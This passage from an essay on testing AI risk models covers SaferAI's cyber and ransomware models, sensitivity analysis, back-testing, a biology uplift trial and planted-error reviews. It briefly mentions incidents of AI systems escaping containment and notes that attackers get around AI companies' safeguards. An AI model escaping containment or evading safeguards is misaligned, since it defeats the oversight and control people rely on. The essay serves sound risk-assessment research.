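Sensitivity analysis can expose missing links and show how much each input affects the result. The table shows these effects for the invented ransomware case, using ranges that are also invented. In that case, 50 groups make four attempts each, one attempt in sixteen succeeds and each success costs $1 million, so expected damage is $12.5 million a year.

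| Input | Plausible range | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 30 to 80 | $7.5 million to $20 million |
| Attempts per group | 3 to 6 | $9.4 million to $18.8 million |
| Chance of success | 0.03 to 0.12 | $6 million to $24 million |
| Damage per success | $0.3 million to $4 million | $3.8 million to $50 million |

A modeller with money for one more study should use it to estimate the damage per success. Jackson and colleagues point out that an error in a parameter matters less if large changes in that parameter barely affect the result.

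But the analysis only varies what is already in the model. It would miss the case where half the attackers are skilled and half are not, in which expected damage is $65.6 million, higher than any figure in the table. The result also depends on the ranges, because if every expert is confidently wrong about a parameter, its range will be narrow and it will seem to have little effect.

SaferAI ran a more general version on its nine cyber models. Murray and colleagues calculated how far the distribution of total risk would shift if they learned the true value of one factor, such as the number of attackers. They found that all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single study would resolve it. But language models supplied the ranges for eight of the nine cyber models, and those ranges were often too narrow.

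### Does the ranking hold?

Another test is whether the same variables come out as most important when different people supply the numbers. Murray and colleagues measure importance with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In a model that only multiplies, the calculation is simple. If AI triples the number of groups and doubles the attacks each one makes, the number of groups accounts for

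ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 2) ≈ 0.61

of the increase.

Three panels, one human and two simulated, estimated SaferAI's ransomware parameters, and their estimates show how much this test can miss. The shares below come from the panels' median estimates for the most capable AI system.

| Panel | Share due to more groups | Share due to more attacks per group | Total attacks each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 61% | 39% | 12,000 |
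| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 31% | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66% | 34% | 157,500 |

All three panels agree on the ranking and nearly agree on the shares, but their totals differ by a factor of up to 19. Jackson and colleagues claim only that a stable ranking shows that a model is internally coherent. An unstable ranking would be more informative, because the advice about which factor to tackle first would then depend on who was on the panel.

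A ranking of factors can reasonably change between scenarios. In the SaferAI models, the factor that drove most of the increase in one scenario could be insignificant in another, and AI may well help a hobbyist and a spy agency in different ways. But some factors had negative shares of the increase, which would mean that AI made attackers less effective. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' narrow ranges, so here the ranking revealed a fault in the elicitation.

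### Past incidents

Back-testing means running a model as it would have stood before some known events and comparing its output with what happened, so the modeller has to leave those events out when building the model. SaferAI set its baselines from incident reports, so checking the baselines against the same reports would not be an independent test. A modeller could instead build a model on data up to 2024 and compare its predictions with what happened in 2025.

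Murray and colleagues propose checking a model's predictions against damage figures collected in a consistent way each year. If the model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and the figures show no change, the modellers should review both their estimates and their choice of variables. This is still a proposal, and it would work only for large effects, such as a tenfold rise. A rise of 30 per cent would not stand out, because ransom payments and recovery costs vary widely from year to year, and attackers change their methods for unrelated reasons while AI systems improve.

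A single incident can test a model's scope and structure, because the modeller can check whether the model contains any path to what happened. The recent incidents in which AI systems escaped containment would fall outside SaferAI's cyber list, because every scenario on it begins with a human attacker. SaferAI chose this limit because it was modelling misuse, but anyone who took the list to cover all cyber risk from AI would have missed these incidents.

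Incidents are much less useful for checking rates. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal who extorted 17 organisations in a month. That pace would come to about 200 a year, which is the number of attacks that SaferAI's ransomware baseline gives for a group of about ten people without AI. This comparison does not confirm a large uplift, because nobody has counted the criminals who tried the same thing and failed.

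### One step in a laboratory

Researchers cannot run an experiment on a whole catastrophe, but they can measure one step towards it in a controlled study. Biology provides a good example. According to a researcher's post for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anyone who used this benchmark as the indicator in a risk model would probably have concluded that AI could now help beginners a great deal in the laboratory.

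Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to either the internet only or both the internet and language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the results. The researchers followed an analysis plan they had registered before they knew who was in which group. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

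Other researchers had collected forecasts beforehand from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Group | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated how well both groups would do, and they expected a benefit from AI that did not appear. But Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports signs of modest help on individual tasks, some of which the AI group completed earlier or in fewer attempts.

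The rest of the field lacks evidence of this kind, but the trial still leaves a wide range of effects possible. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the true rate with AI could be as high as about 13 per cent, which still excludes the forecast of 27 per cent. But a risk model multiplies the probabilities of its steps, so its estimate depends on the ratio of the two groups' success rates. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. By a standard calculation, the trial is compatible with any ratio from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have more than doubled this step's contribution to the risk without the trial detecting it.

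The trial is also relevant to how a risk model is structured, because it tests the link between a benchmark and what people can do with the AI system. One of the groups in SaferAI's malware pilot had doubted that link for hacking puzzles. The result gives modellers a reason to make the link weaker and less certain in their models. It doesn't show that the link is missing, and it covers only novices using AI systems that are now more than a year old.

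Similar experiments are possible for some cyber steps. Jackson and colleagues describe studies that measure how much novice hackers gain from unrestricted access to an AI system, and suggest comparing the results with a risk model's estimates before adding those results to the model. But Murray and colleagues note that no one can recruit elite state hackers for a trial of real espionage. An experiment also can't measure the effect of an AI system that doesn't exist yet, and forecasting that effect is one of the main reasons to build a risk model.

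### A dated record of assumptions

A model can become inaccurate after it is finished. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues recommended recording the assumption behind each parameter, the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. Modellers would then use threat reports, incident databases and AI companies' usage logs to identify assumptions that were no longer true. Participants generally agreed that models should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule.

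SaferAI's cyber study has no such list of triggers, but its published assumptions are specific enough to build one from. The triggers in this table are illustrations.

| Assumption | Basis | Trigger for revision |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI systems solve 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench | Scores as of October 2025 | A system solves the next task on SaferAI's scale |
| Determined attackers can get around AI companies' safeguards | Reports of successful attempts | Safeguards withstand months of expert attack |
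| Attackers adopt AI faster than defenders | Published research | Most small companies use AI-based defences |
| Ransomware groups both steal files and encrypt them | Past attacks | Most large groups only steal |

Murray and colleagues already report that the last of these is changing, since the ransomware group Cl0p now mostly steals data without encrypting it. A record like this shows which assumptions have gone out of date, but not which were wrong from the start or never written down. For example, the modellers who assumed that Czech cattle graze outdoors all winter would probably not have listed that as an assumption.

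### Three planted errors

These tests all examine the model, but Murray and colleagues also tested the review process. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, rewrote the rationales to match, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three false probabilities, and they concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk, although their published log makes the result look weaker.

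| Attack step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the company's machines | 50% | 85% | "probably a little high"; suggested 60% |
| Gaining administrator-level control | 70% | 90% | "feel a little high, too" |
| Collecting confidential files | 90% | 25% | "I don't expect this would be a significant blocker" |

The reviewer knew in advance that the model might contain false values, which would make anyone more suspicious, yet two of his three objections were mild. The log also omits his comments on the nine genuine probabilities. If he called most of those a little high as well, his objections to the two inflated numbers don't show that he could tell them apart from the rest.

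Three trials are also too few. If a reviewer catches each error with probability r, the chance of catching three out of three is r³. For r = 0.37 this is

0.37³ ≈ 0.05,

so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result is compatible with a reviewer who misses almost two errors in three. To show in the same way that he catches at least 90 per cent, he would have to find 29 in a row. And that would be evidence about one man, when SaferAI used different reviewers for different models.

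More importantly, all three planted errors were wrong numbers. A reviewer reading a list of twelve probabilities sees each one, but a missing cause isn't on the list.

### Two organisations and two panels

A stronger study could combine methods that nuclear analysts, the Chernobyl modellers and SaferAI have each used separately. Two organisations would work from the same written method, to test whether a framework gives the same answers when a different organisation uses it. If the method were SaferAI's, one team could come from SaferAI, but the other should have no ties to it. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has the right skills and has already studied phishing, but its researchers co-wrote the workshop report with SaferAI's.

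1. An independent organiser chooses a scenario that neither team has published on and that happens often enough to produce data, such as phishing attacks on small law firms. The organiser defines the actors, the period and the harm, and leaves the structure to the teams.
2. Each team builds its model alone and deposits it with the organiser, together with a dated record of its assumptions.
3. Two recruiters who don't share contacts each assemble a panel of ten. Both panels estimate the parameters of both models without knowing who built them.
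4. The panels then review the structures. Some reviewers receive a copy with a planted fault, such as a missing common cause, a reversed arrow or a deleted route of attack, and others receive the original. The organiser counts false alarms as well as detections.
5. Before any results come in, each team registers predictions, with ranges, for quantities that someone will measure within a year.

A study in which both panels estimate both models separates two sources of disagreement that an ordinary study mixes together. In this invented example, the highest and lowest estimates are the same in both columns.

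| Estimate of annual damage | If the structures cause the gap | If the panels cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's model, first panel | $20 million | $20 million |
| Team A's model, second panel | $25 million | $90 million |
| Team B's model, first panel | $90 million | $25 million |
| Team B's model, second panel | $100 million | $100 million |

In the first case, consulting more experts about the numbers would waste money. In the second, the framework's structure is reproducible, but its results depend on which experts the organisers invite.

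Good candidates for the registered predictions include the result of a controlled study in which volunteers carry out authorised phishing tests with and without AI, and next year's figures from a named security firm. Murray and colleagues suggest checking a similar prediction from one of their models, that ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks that combine theft and encryption once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. They think security firms should be able to see this increase. They also advise recording the best open and the best closed AI systems at each date, because attackers use them differently.

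The study would take a lot of experts' time. SaferAI's experts each needed up to a month of part-time work per model, so twenty experts working on two models could need forty months of part-time work in total. At SaferAI's recruitment rate of nine in 43, the recruiters would need to invite about 95 people. A smaller study without the second panel would still show whether the two structures give different answers, but not how much those answers depend on whom the organisers invite.

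The organiser should write down in advance what would count as failure. The clearest sign that the framework does not generalise would be if the two teams' 90 per cent ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap, whichever panel supplied the numbers. The answer would then depend on who built the model, and each team's range would have left out that uncertainty. The organiser should also set a maximum width for the ranges, since teams can always make them overlap by widening them enough.

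The predictions would help to identify the source of any errors. If SaferAI's predictions were right and the other team's were wrong, SaferAI's staff probably know something that they haven't put in the written method, and they could try to add it. If both teams agreed and were wrong in the same direction, the most likely cause would be something they both took from the method, such as the link from benchmark scores to attackers' success.
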